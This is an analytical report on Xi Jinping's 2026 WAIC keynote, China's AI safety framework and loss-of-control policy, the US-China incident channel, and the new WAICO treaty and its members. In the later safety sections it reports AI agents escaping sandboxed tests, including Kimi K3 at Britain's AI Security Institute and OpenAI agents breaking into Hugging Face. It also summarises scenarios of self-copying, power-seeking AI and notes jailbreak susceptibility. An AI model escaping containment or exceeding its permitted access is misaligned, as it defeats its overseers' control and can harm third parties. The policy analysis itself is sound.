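Xi's call for countries to align their development strategies goes beyond the usual coordination of rules and standards, because a development strategy also covers what a country builds, buys and subsidises. He didn't explain how far he wanted this alignment to go or what the framework would contain. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026), in *Framing AI at the UN*, regard such vagueness as deliberate. They studied China's statements on AI at the UN in 2024 and 2025 and found that their central feature was "normative ambiguity", broad principles that leave a lot of room for interpretation. Keynotes are usually vague, so this one sentence is weak evidence that the vagueness is deliberate.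 The stronger evidence is that China had repeated it in several settings over two years without adding detail.

### "Historical injustice"

Xi ended the fourth observation by saying that countries should avoid creating "new historical injustice in AI". None of the earlier Chinese texts on AI governance uses this expression. Unlike "gap" and "divide", the terms those texts use, "injustice" implies that somebody is at fault.

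The word "new" implies an older injustice, which Xi had already identified. At a summit with African leaders in September 2024, he said that the Western approach to modernization had "inflicted immense sufferings on developing countries", and he credited China and African countries with trying to redress the "historical injustices of the modernization process" (Beijing Municipal Government, 2024). African delegates in Shanghai would probably have recognised the reference. In the 2026 keynote, Xi applied this established phrase from his diplomacy with Africa to a technology for the first time in this series.

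The keynote's reference to injustice strengthens China's case to developing countries by making training and equipment look like something they are owed. In October 2024, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs paired the injustices suffered by Africa with a call to increase developing countries' "representation and voice" in global governance. The 2023 Initiative made the same call for AI. In the keynote, Xi offered capacity building as the remedy and did not mention representation. WAICO may give its members a voice, but only some developing countries are members.

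The phrase may become awkward for China too. Costigan notes that Beijing's claim to belong to the developing world is harder to sustain as its economic power grows. If it is unjust for AI to be concentrated in a few rich countries, other governments may ask what China, as one of the two leading AI powers, owes them.

### Xi's account of the record

The second half of the speech is about China. Xi first described domestic progress, including the trillion-yuan figure for the smart economy, and then safety rules, where he presented an earlier instruction as an achievement. In April 2025 he told officials to "hasten to formulate and improve" laws, policies, application norms and ethical standards for AI. In July 2026 he told the conference that China was "continuously improving" the same four things, in the same order. He left out the instruction to draw up new laws, and China still had no comprehensive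 AI law.

Xi's list of China's international contributions begins with his own proposal ("Since I proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative"). He credits everything after that, from the UN resolution to WAICO, to "the Chinese side" (*Zhongfang*). Guterres (2026), in *Secretary-General*, also praised the 2023 Initiative from the same stage, which helped establish it as the starting point.

Other official lists are longer. When China sent its main AI texts to a UN commission on science and technology for a November 2025 meeting, it included the Shanghai Declaration and the 2025 Action Plan. The foreign ministry's arms control department lists both on its web page *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, along with a 2025 submission to the UN on military AI.

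Xi omitted both the Declaration and the Action Plan, most likely because China issued them in the name of WAIC, whereas it proposed or launched every item on his list as a government. The omission was probably not a slight to Li Qiang, who opened both conferences, since Xi included the AI Plus initiative and WAICO, which Li had announced.

The Chinese version of this passage ends with China steadily contributing "Chinese solutions" (*Zhongguo fang'an*), while the English version has only "contributing steadily". Xi had told the Politburo that AI "can be an international public good". In Shanghai he described China as a provider of such goods, then announced training places, regional centres and a weather-warning system. He closed by mentioning loss of control and offering to be "more open".

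### What Xi left out

Neither the English text of the keynote nor the Chinese original contains the word "sovereignty" (*zhuquan*), although the 2023 Initiative had a paragraph on it and both later plans included it among their principles.

Xi's keynote has no passage about foreign suppliers obeying local law. This was almost certainly a matter of style, since such a passage would have fitted badly into a speech that used images of symphonies and gardens. In the chair's statement, China listed respect for "the sovereignty of countries" among WAICO's principles and called for respect for differences in social systems. *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (Yao, 2026) describes that respect for difference as "especially worth noting". Xi's remarks on the uniqueness of each country's culture also make part of this argument, in friendlier terms.

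Xi dropped the 2023 formula "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules", but the chair's statement revived it. He also said nothing about jobs, although his 2018 letter to the conference had named employment as a problem. The chair's statement has a full paragraph on employment. Military AI is missing from both the keynote and the chair's statement, although the white paper had called for human control of weapons a month earlier. China may have wanted to keep the subject out of a conference about cooperation and trade.

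Xi's keynote described the UN as having an "important role", which is weaker in both Chinese and English than the 2025 Action Plan's term, "main channel". The Action Plan also supported the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue by name, while Xi named neither body. In the English text, he asked countries to "recognize the important role of the United Nations". The Chinese wording is firmer, because there he asked them to make that role effective (*qieshi fahui*), not just acknowledge it.

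This does not appear to have been a change of policy. Xi seems to have based the fourth observation on the Politburo text and added a reference to the UN, which that text does not mention. In the chair's statement, China also supported both UN bodies by name and called for the UN to play a "central role" in global governance.

Even so, the chair's statement also omits "main channel". As recently as April 2026, Li Song, China's envoy in Vienna, said that China firmly supported the UN as the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026). Three months later China founded WAICO, which Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes as operating outside the UN system. China therefore has a reason to stop calling the UN the main channel. But two texts from a single conference are too little to establish a shift,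 and Chinese diplomats could dispel the suspicion by using the phrase again. When Yao discussed the chair's statement in late August, he wrote of the UN's "core role".

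## What the keynote says about safety and loss of control

Xi raised safety in three places in the keynote. In his second observation he said AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and asked countries to take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. He wanted laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI is "always under human control". Later he described China's work to keep AI "safe, secure and controllable". Near the end he said people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", with AI advancing so fast.

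Loss of control (*shikong*) is the risk that AI systems act in ways people can no longer direct or stop. Xi's use of the phrase pleased Western groups that worry about this risk. One of them is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI. Its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) puts the phrase first and presents it as a warning that AI could escape human control. That reading is fair but goes a little further than Xi did, since he described no scenario and named no type of system.

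In the Chinese text, Xi says that the faster AI develops, the more people need to set its direction, judge the degree (*chidu*) of regulation precisely and improve safeguards against loss of control in good time. Judging the degree precisely can mean avoiding too much regulation as well as too little, a balance that the English version loses.

### Dating the phrases

| Phrase in the keynote | Earlier Chinese text | Xi's own earlier use |
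|---|---|---|
| "Safe, secure and controllable" | 2017 Plan | 2023 Initiative, with "equitable" added |
| AI "always under human control" | 2023 Initiative | 2023 Initiative |
| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | April 2025 study session | April 2025 study session |
| "Inherent and secondary risks" | AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024 | Apparently none |
| "Forestall loss of control" | AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024 | January 2026, about future technologies in general |

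The keynote's line about human control is almost unchanged from the 2023 Initiative, which paired it with a call to test AI systems according to their level of risk. The keynote mentions monitoring but no tests, risk tiers or limits on what a system may do.

Xi listed the same three systems, in the same order, when he spoke to the Politburo in April 2025. In Shanghai he put laws ahead of them and addressed the list to every country. In the English version, he says "we should put in place" these systems. The Chinese verb phrase, *tuidong goujian*, is closer to "promote the building of", which allows more time to build them.

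"Inherent and secondary risks" probably comes from the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide to AI risks that Chinese standards experts wrote under the cyberspace regulator. The official translation hides the connection, because translators of the Framework use "derivative" where the keynote has "secondary". According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the Framework's drafters sorted risks into three classes:

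- inherent risks, which come from the technology itself, such as biased training data or a model whose workings nobody can explain
- application risks, which come from its use, such as deepfakes or help with making weapons
- derivative risks, which are wider effects such as lost jobs, heavy electricity use and, at the extreme, a self-aware AI beyond human control

Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, reads Xi's pair of risks as "internal" and "external" to AI systems. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, she argues that this overlaps with Western concerns about misuse and about misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. It does overlap, but the Framework's classes differ from hers. The Framework puts misuse under application risks, which Xi covered separately when he spoke of "abuses and malicious use". It puts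 loss of control under derivative risks, so a reader who looks for it only in the word "inherent" may miss it.

### "Loss of control" before July 2026

In DigiChina's forum, Rebecca Arcesati says the keynote contains Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She adds that he had already warned in January about future technologies in general.

Xi's January remark did not become public until June. On 30 January 2026 the Politburo held a study session on "future industries", which include quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI (mostly robots). In the full text of his speech, Xi calls for the familiar monitoring, warning and response systems, this time to prepare for "technology out of control" (*jishu shikong*), ethical lapses and data abuse. The official summary, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the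 CCP Politburo* (2026), mentions only guarding against "related risks". The Party journal *Qiushi* published the speech on 1 June, as industry minister Li Lecheng (2026) notes in *Accelerating Forward-Looking Layout and Development of Future Industries*. Outsiders therefore learned of Xi's concern only about six weeks before he repeated it in Shanghai.

Arcesati's claim holds up, with a small qualification. The technologies Xi discussed in January included robots, so AI was already part of what might get out of control. She was also sensible to write "known", since outsiders usually see only summaries of these sessions.

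For China, however, the idea was nearly two years old. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, released the first version of the Framework on 9 September 2024 to implement Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to the introduction to *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The Framework could not rule out that future AI would acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

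The second version, of September 2025, went further by describing a possible sudden leap in an AI system's intelligence before the system seeks power, and by adding a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Xi's speech closely parallels both halves of that principle in its references to a "trusted tool" and to measures to forestall loss of control.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes an appendix to the Framework whose first topic is loss of control. The appendix says people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and the drafters suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. According to China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote in a commentary on the cyberspace regulator's website that the Framework aims to protect national security, social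 stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

The Framework is guidance and carries no penalties, but loss of control had also entered government policy before Xi spoke. On 8 May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) treats them as the first of their kind in China. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the security risks of agents. Under them, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

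The change in July was the speaker's rank. A ministry or company could treat a committee's scenario about self-copying AI as a matter for specialists. That is harder now that the head of the Party has raised loss of control in front of foreign leaders, even though he gave it only half a sentence.

### Who is supposed to be in control

"Controllable" (*kekong*) is an older and vaguer term than "loss of control". Its meanings range from political control to reliance on domestic technology. When Xi asked the Politburo for "autonomous, controllable" chips and software in April 2025, he meant chips and software that no foreign government could cut off.

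In the keynote, Xi followed "secure and controllable" with remarks about a trusted tool, abuse and human control, so he was presumably talking about people's control over AI systems rather than reliance on domestic technology. The term *shikong* ("loss of control") supports this reading, because it refers to a failure that buying Chinese chips does not prevent.

Chatham House argues that human control in China effectively means control by Party bodies such as the cyberspace regulator. Sheehan and Singer similarly write that AI which escaped human control would also escape the Party's control.

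Good evidence supports this view. Sheehan and Singer find that control over politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules so far. The regulator that guided the Framework is also the country's chief internet censor. When a Chinese official says that a model must stay under control, a developer has good reason to think first of the model's political output.

But the two meanings are compatible. A ruling party that wants to control everything has an especially strong reason to fear a machine that nobody controls. A circuit breaker also has no obvious use in censoring a chatbot. Chatham House says China also wants to resist artificial general intelligence that trains itself beyond human control. That may be China's policy, but Xi did not mention general intelligence in the keynote.

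Arcesati points to a third possibility. The day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal published an essay that, in her reading, leans towards a broad idea of human control, which includes preserving human judgement and power as people come to rely on AI. On that view, people could lose control by handing over too many decisions, even if AI systems work as intended. This would fit rather well with Xi's first opening question, about how to live with thinking machines.

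### Has the leadership's view changed?

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". Chinese leaders used to mention safety last in their remarks on AI, if at all. While Chinese models lagged, officials thought regulating applications was enough and treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Lu argues that now that the models are close to the frontier, Beijing needs to show that it shares international concerns if it wants to lead. She also notes that Xi gave AI safety more attention than usual at a national science conference a few days before WAIC.

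Her point about placement is weaker than it seems because Xi's four observations follow the order of his four global initiatives, where security comes second whatever the subject. He could still have filled the second observation with complaints about American export controls, but he gave them only one sentence.

The argument from capability is better, and events soon supported it. In August, according to The Straits Times, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a closed test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. After that, Beijing could no longer regard AI systems that evade their controls as a purely American problem.

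Arcesati is more doubtful. She thinks the reference to inherent risks could show concern about unpredictable models, but finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as safety researchers understand it. The keynote supports her doubt. Xi prescribed monitoring and emergency response, which would also suit a chemical plant or a flood, whereas a leader worried about alignment might be expected to mention alignment research or the possibility that a model deceives its testers. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) likewise reports that Chinese policymakers mostly see AI as powerful but governable.

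Two Americans who attended the conference had different impressions. Paul Triolo called Xi's reference to safety "groundbreaking" and quoted a leading safety researcher who joked that the remarks "could have been written by me". Alvin Wang Graylin, in the same collection, reported that regulators still focused on information security and content, and that people close to the regulators defined safety in those terms. He also reported that loss of control was largely absent from the priorities of Chinese AI companies, which treated safety as compliance. Several companies argued that American chip controls made this worse by leaving them less computing power for tests.

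Triolo and Graylin were mostly describing different people. Triolo had been listening to research institutes, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which tests models and agents, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which studies catastrophic risks. Graylin was describing regulators and companies. If both are right, China has a growing community of experts who mean roughly what Western researchers mean by loss of control, but its regulatory system mostly doesn't act on that concern yet. The experts can now quote Xi's speech in support of their views.

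### Rules and tests since July

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China made the most testable prediction, that China would tighten regulation at home, most likely with more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. She based this on Xi's call for laws, monitoring and emergency response. That call was advice to all countries, and in the domestic part of the speech Xi said only that China was "continuously improving" its rules. But Chinese officials would hardly read the call as meant only for other countries.

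Xi's speech joined a regulatory trend that was already under way. Four days before the keynote, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had started building a safety benchmark for large models, aimed at problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. Zhao (2026), in *China's new AI rules*, counts three regulatory developments in July, on AI ethics, agents and human-like AI, and sees a move from broad principles to detailed rules. Officials must have drafted most of this before the speech.

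Later steps are better evidence, but the sources for them are weaker. In August Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small trade site, reports that in September the cyberspace regulator published a third version of the Framework covering agents and open-source models. In November *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (AiSeek, 2026), an aggregator's summary of Bloomberg and other reports, described planned standards meant partly to address the danger of AI escaping human control, but gave no timetable.

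Mills describes more traditional enforcement, in which the regulator punished apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking labelling rules. Those rules concern content, which fits Graylin's account.

Schaefer's forecast about testing before release has not clearly come true. China already required security assessments, and its standards let developers commission outside ones. But Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, perhaps the country's most capable evaluator, could demand access to other companies' models before launch, or that its findings automatically affected a regulator's approval. The laboratory also builds its own models, so it would be evaluating competitors.

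Chinese AI companies publish very little about their safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results at or before launch. Companies may have run other tests in private. Almost all of the period studied came before the keynote, so the figures are a baseline for judging how much practice changes after it.

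Later, around the start of December, DeepSeek published a policy on managing severe risks, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models, as Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. Schaefer expected this kind of change, although this is the company's own policy and not a government rule.

Officials also still use "AI security" in its older sense of protection from foreign threats. On 13 September State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. He may well be right, but two months earlier Xi had asked countries not to overstretch the concept of national security in AI. When Anthropic's leaders called for slower development, the Party newspaper Global Times dismissed the call as a "Cold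 War" tactic.

### The dialogue with Washington

Cooperation with the United States has moved faster than Chinese law. The two governments held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. They agreed on a new round at the Beijing summit in May 2026, before the keynote, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The former American officials whom Chow cites supported the talks partly as a way for Washington to learn how advanced and how vulnerable Chinese AI was.

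In September, negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called "candid, in-depth and constructive". Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), he and President Trump's government agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November.

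The channel is the most concrete step on loss of control that Xi has agreed to since the speech. It applies his idea of early warning and emergency response between two countries, and incidents that summer had shown why they might need it. Besides Kimi K3's evasion in Britain, OpenAI agents had escaped a test in July and broken into Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models. Investigators there used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse the attack because more restricted American models had been less useful.

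Progress since then is hard to judge. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the November talks had not yet taken place. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its models. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

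Those details will decide whether the channel is useful. Participants in a WAIC session that Graylin attended had suggested basing it on the 1972 agreement that helped the American and Soviet navies avoid collisions at sea while remaining enemies. For AI, they proposed a shared list of incident types, a common reporting format and thresholds for deciding which incidents are urgent. Without a threshold, a government can decide that a model's escape from a sandbox at one of its companies was too small to report.

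## The World AI Cooperation Organization: from proposal to treaty

WAICO is the only item on Xi's list of Chinese contributions that other governments had to sign. Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 with few details, and the treaty of 16 July 2026 settled some of what he had left open. By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. Only China and Russia are known to have approved the treaty domestically.

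### What the agreement sets up

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" headquartered in Shanghai. "Independent" means that it belongs to no larger body, including the UN, though it follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

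SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes the organisation's structure under the agreement. SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese work on technical standards. A Council takes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can create subsidiary bodies and working groups, and can admit states that have not joined and other intergovernmental organisations as observers. Any state may become a member. SESEC mentions no role for companies, universities or campaign groups, although the 2023 Initiative gave companies and civil society a part in making international rules.

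The principles take respect for national sovereignty and for the diversity of civilizations from China's own texts. The phrase "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI adds "ethical" to the Biden administration's wording, and the "non-discriminatory environment" for AI resembles a line in the 2024 UN resolution.

The sovereignty clause is the most significant of these. Every WAICO signatory has accepted sovereignty as a principle for AI, whereas the UN resolution's 143 sponsors backed a text that never mentions it by name. The signatories' acceptance is therefore better evidence of support for China's position, though the clause is hardly radical, since most international organisations respect their members' sovereignty. Neither the ministry's summary of the agreement nor SESEC's mentions human rights, but the UN Charter includes them among its purposes, so they may enter WAICO's treaty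 indirectly.

WAICO can most likely recommend rules for AI to its members but not impose them. A treaty commits the states that ratify it to whatever it contains, but that doesn't mean the new organisation can issue binding rules of its own. Neither account gives WAICO's Council that power, and the work SESEC describes, such as training, policy exchanges and joint research, would not need it. By contrast, governments that ratify the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI accept duties to protect human rights, but the convention did not create a new organisation.

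The two summaries also leave out how the Council votes, who pays, how a member can leave and how many ratifications the treaty needs to take effect. SESEC cites a copy of the full agreement on Digital Watch, a website on digital policy, so the answers may well be public, but commentators have said little about them.

If the Council works by consensus, as China wanted for AI rules in 2023, nobody can outvote China in an organisation it hosts, whereas a group of small states could do so under majority voting. Funding matters too, because paying regular dues shows more clearly that a government values the organisation than attending at China's expense does.

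### How the plan changed in a year

| Element | What China said in 2025 | What the 2026 accounts describe |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Shanghai, "tentatively" | Shanghai |
| Membership | Any willing government | Any state, with observers at the Council's discretion |
| Governing bodies | Not described | Council and Secretariat |
| First task | Technical and ethical guidelines | Capacity building |
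| Rules and standards | A global framework and international standards, formed gradually | A "fair and equitable" system of global governance |
| The UN | WAICO would support its work | WAICO will help carry out UN agreements on digital policy and development |

The main change is in the organisation's priorities. Ma Zhaoxu, the vice-minister who explained the proposal in 2025, said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. SESEC now lists three priorities, which do not include writing guidelines. The first is capacity building, and the second is a platform, in the spirit of AI Plus, to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it. The third is support for the UN, including the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement among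 UN members on digital policy.

WAICO's mandate still includes technical standards and interoperability, according to *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, an explainer from the Indian foreign-affairs magazine India's World. But these may not be an early priority. China now presents WAICO more as a source of help than as a rule-maker, which is odd because Xi put global rules ahead of help for the Global South in the keynote.

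China may have made this change to attract members. A government short of engineers and computing power has more reason to join a training programme than to rush into a dispute over standards. Caixin Global reported that Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked the conference for practical results such as wider access to advanced models and computing power.

### The 38 founders

SESEC's list gives 37 countries. It counts Russia as Asian, but the table puts Russia in Europe.

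| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Ethiopia, Cameroon, Kenya, Congo (Brazzaville), Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
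| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

The first group signed at a ceremony with fairly senior guests. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, and Russia sent Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff to President Putin. Esther Dweck, Brazil's minister for public management, represented her country, according to a photo caption in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

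Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records a quieter second round, in which Dominica's ambassador signed on 30 July and the other seven countries followed a day later. Ministers signed for Brunei and Togo, a chargé d'affaires for Vietnam, and ambassadors for the rest. The foreign ministry's figure of 38 in November implies one more founder, which its spokesman did not name.

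Most of the founders are developing countries, but they also include Russia, Belarus and Serbia, which are not in the Global South on any usual definition. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Slovak institute for Asian studies, introduces the founders as "29 countries in the Global South", although one of its own contributors names all three exceptions a few paragraphs later. The list of founders affects who else might join, because Western governments have sanctions on Russia, Belarus and Iran and would find it awkward to sit in a body whose main business is sharing technology with its members.

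SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Their share of the world's population is closer to two-fifths, and China alone accounts for more than 40% of the 37 countries' combined population.

The signatories overlap heavily with a group China had already brought together. All nine countries named in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's (SCO) 2025 statement on AI have signed the WAICO treaty. India, the only SCO member not named in that statement, has not signed. Seven of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, have also joined. Thailand has not, though it evidently still cooperates with China on AI. At the conference, Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul spoke mainly about using AI against online fraud and human trafficking, and he welcomed China's part in a Thai platform for sharing intelligence across borders.

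Many other guests also chose not to sign. The Shanghai Municipal Government counted 102 official delegations, far more than the 29 signatories, though some came from organisations that could not have joined.

India is the most important developing country outside WAICO. India's World reports that India sent a delegation led by a joint secretary, a senior civil servant, and is the only founding member of BRICS not to have joined. The magazine attributes this to poor relations with China and worry about Chinese influence in critical technology. Indian companies nevertheless use Chinese open-weight models to save money. Nigeria, Bangladesh, Mexico, Egypt and the Philippines, all with more than 100 million people, are also missing from the list of 37. The absence of Nigeria and Egypt is a little more surprising because they were early sponsors of China's UN resolution.

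The list does not include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia or any member of the European Union. India's World predicts that no Western or strongly Western-aligned country will join.

That forecast seems reasonable, but the founders are not a bloc opposed to the West. Serbia and Georgia are candidates for EU membership, and Georgia was among the first to sign the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024. Brazil and Indonesia, both large democracies, trade heavily with the United States. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are among the five countries in the American chip rules of November, which gives them a practical reason to want a second supplier.

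### Ratification and setting up

Xi announced on 17 July that WAICO had been established, and Xinhua reported it under the headline *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The announcement was legally premature because no government had yet ratified the treaty.

China was the first to ratify the agreement. The Standing Committee of its legislature voted to do so on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption, ratifies agreement* (2026) reported. The Standing Committee's one-sentence decision (2026) contains no reservations. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that ratifying first showed China's sincerity as the proposer and host. According to Yicai's report of his briefing (2026), he promised to push for WAICO to start operating, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for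 the Global South.

Russia came next, with the state broadcaster Vesti (2026) reporting on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement. In treaty law, acceptance has the same effect as ratification. Under the decree, the Russian foreign ministry must notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined.

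The other founders have announced little. Some need a vote in parliament, which can take years even when nobody objects. As of early December, nobody appears to have named a head for the Secretariat or a date for the first Council meeting. WAICO was then nearly five months old and still in preparation, while China's mediation organisation in Hong Kong had opened about five months after its signing ceremony.

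Kazakhstan is a founding member, and President Tokayev has already offered to host a regional office for Central Asia there, according to Caixin Global. He also wanted AI governance to cover the whole supply chain, from semiconductors to ethics, which goes well beyond the priorities SESEC lists.

### What Guterres said

China says WAICO supports the UN, and António Guterres's presence helped it make that case. The secretary-general attended the signing, although the foreign ministry's account quotes no remarks by him. According to Xinhua, he told the conference the next day that WAICO was a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative.

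That is friendly, but it describes WAICO's origins and does not make it part of the UN. According to Xinhua, he then said that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Xinhua presents this as support for WAICO, but it is at least as good an argument for the UN, where 193 countries have seats.

Caixin Global reports that Guterres also used the speech to promote a UN network for AI capacity building, which more than 20 countries including China have joined, and a global fund for AI development that the UN would soon propose. Both would do some of the work that WAICO has made its first priority. He praised China's open-source models and called for countries to use international law as the basis for recognising one another's standards for testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability. China had proposed mutual recognition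 of safety assessments in its 2025 Action Plan. WAICO would be an obvious place to try this, though China has not said it will do so there.

How well WAICO fits with the UN's work on AI will depend partly on where China sends its money, trainers and equipment. If China pays into the UN fund as well as WAICO, its claim to support the UN will look strong. If it sends its trainers and equipment only through WAICO, other governments will have less reason to use the UN's network. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, before the outcome will be clear.

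### WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI

SESEC describes WAICO as oriented towards developing countries and as a counterpart to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). Canada, France and 13 other founders launched GPAI in 2020. It now works through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. GPAI members commit to the OECD's principles on AI, which include human rights and democratic values.

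The two differ most in how they choose members. A government that wants to join GPAI has to accept those principles, whereas WAICO is open to any state. *WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order* (Vaknin, 2026), a paper for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, cites a Tsinghua University study that finds WAICO's openness and emphasis on development distinctive. GPAI gives a large role to experts from universities, companies and civil society. As far as the published summaries show, governments make the decisions in WAICO, and only states and intergovernmental organisations can be observers.

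WAICO has a more formal legal basis than GPAI, which has no founding treaty. But GPAI is much more established in practice, because it has years of published research and the support of OECD staff, while WAICO has only its treaty and a headquarters.

Governments can join both WAICO and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to GPAI and have signed the WAICO treaty. Serbia hosted GPAI's summit in Belgrade in December 2024.

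GPAI and the OECD are also outside the UN, and rich countries have used them to agree on AI principles among themselves. This weakens the common complaint that China, through WAICO, is building an institution parallel to the UN. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), an academic study written before the signing, compares 15 AI governance bodies and agreements and concludes that AI governance is acquiring a "second center of gravity", in addition to a first that, on this view, was already outside the UN.

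### What WAICO is for

Michael Caster, who heads the China programme at the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, is the most pessimistic. In the CEIAS collection he argues that China uses the language of "true multilateralism" to justify parallel institutions under its own leadership, and that its idea of state sovereignty over the internet leaves human rights law with little force. He thinks WAICO only has to make China's approach look normal, by training officials, setting standards and building networks, so that members promote it in places with more influence. He does not expect WAICO to replace existing bodies.

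Caster also thinks China supports the UN selectively, favouring processes that governments control, including parts of the Global Digital Compact, over those in which companies and civil society participate fully, such as the Internet Governance Forum. WAICO's priorities fit this view fairly well, since SESEC's summary mentions the Compact but not the Forum. But the Compact also commits governments to human rights online, so if WAICO carried out all of it, it would not be the body Caster fears.

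Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, sees WAICO mostly as a container for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. She thinks that treating it mainly as a maker of norms "might be the wrong starting point". It would give China more partners, a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN, and new openings for Chinese AI. Standards might then spread with the models and equipment, without anyone negotiating a document.

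She also sees a possible safety benefit. Studies have found that some leading Chinese models are easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. If WAICO encouraged better testing, the countries using those models would benefit.

Blablová's description fits the evidence so far better than Caster's. Capacity building comes first in the priorities, Guo stressed it again in November, and WAICO has issued no guidelines. But Caster's argument is about the effects of training and contacts over many years, so a few months without a rule are weak evidence against it. Despite their difference in tone, both expect China's influence to spread through practical cooperation, and both expect members to help China elsewhere.

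Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, takes a position between theirs. India's World quotes him describing China's approach as "selective shaping". He argues that China works where it has an advantage, in standards, capacity building and coalitions of developing countries, rather than trying to redesign all of AI governance. This explains why WAICO can look like both an aid programme and a diplomatic project.

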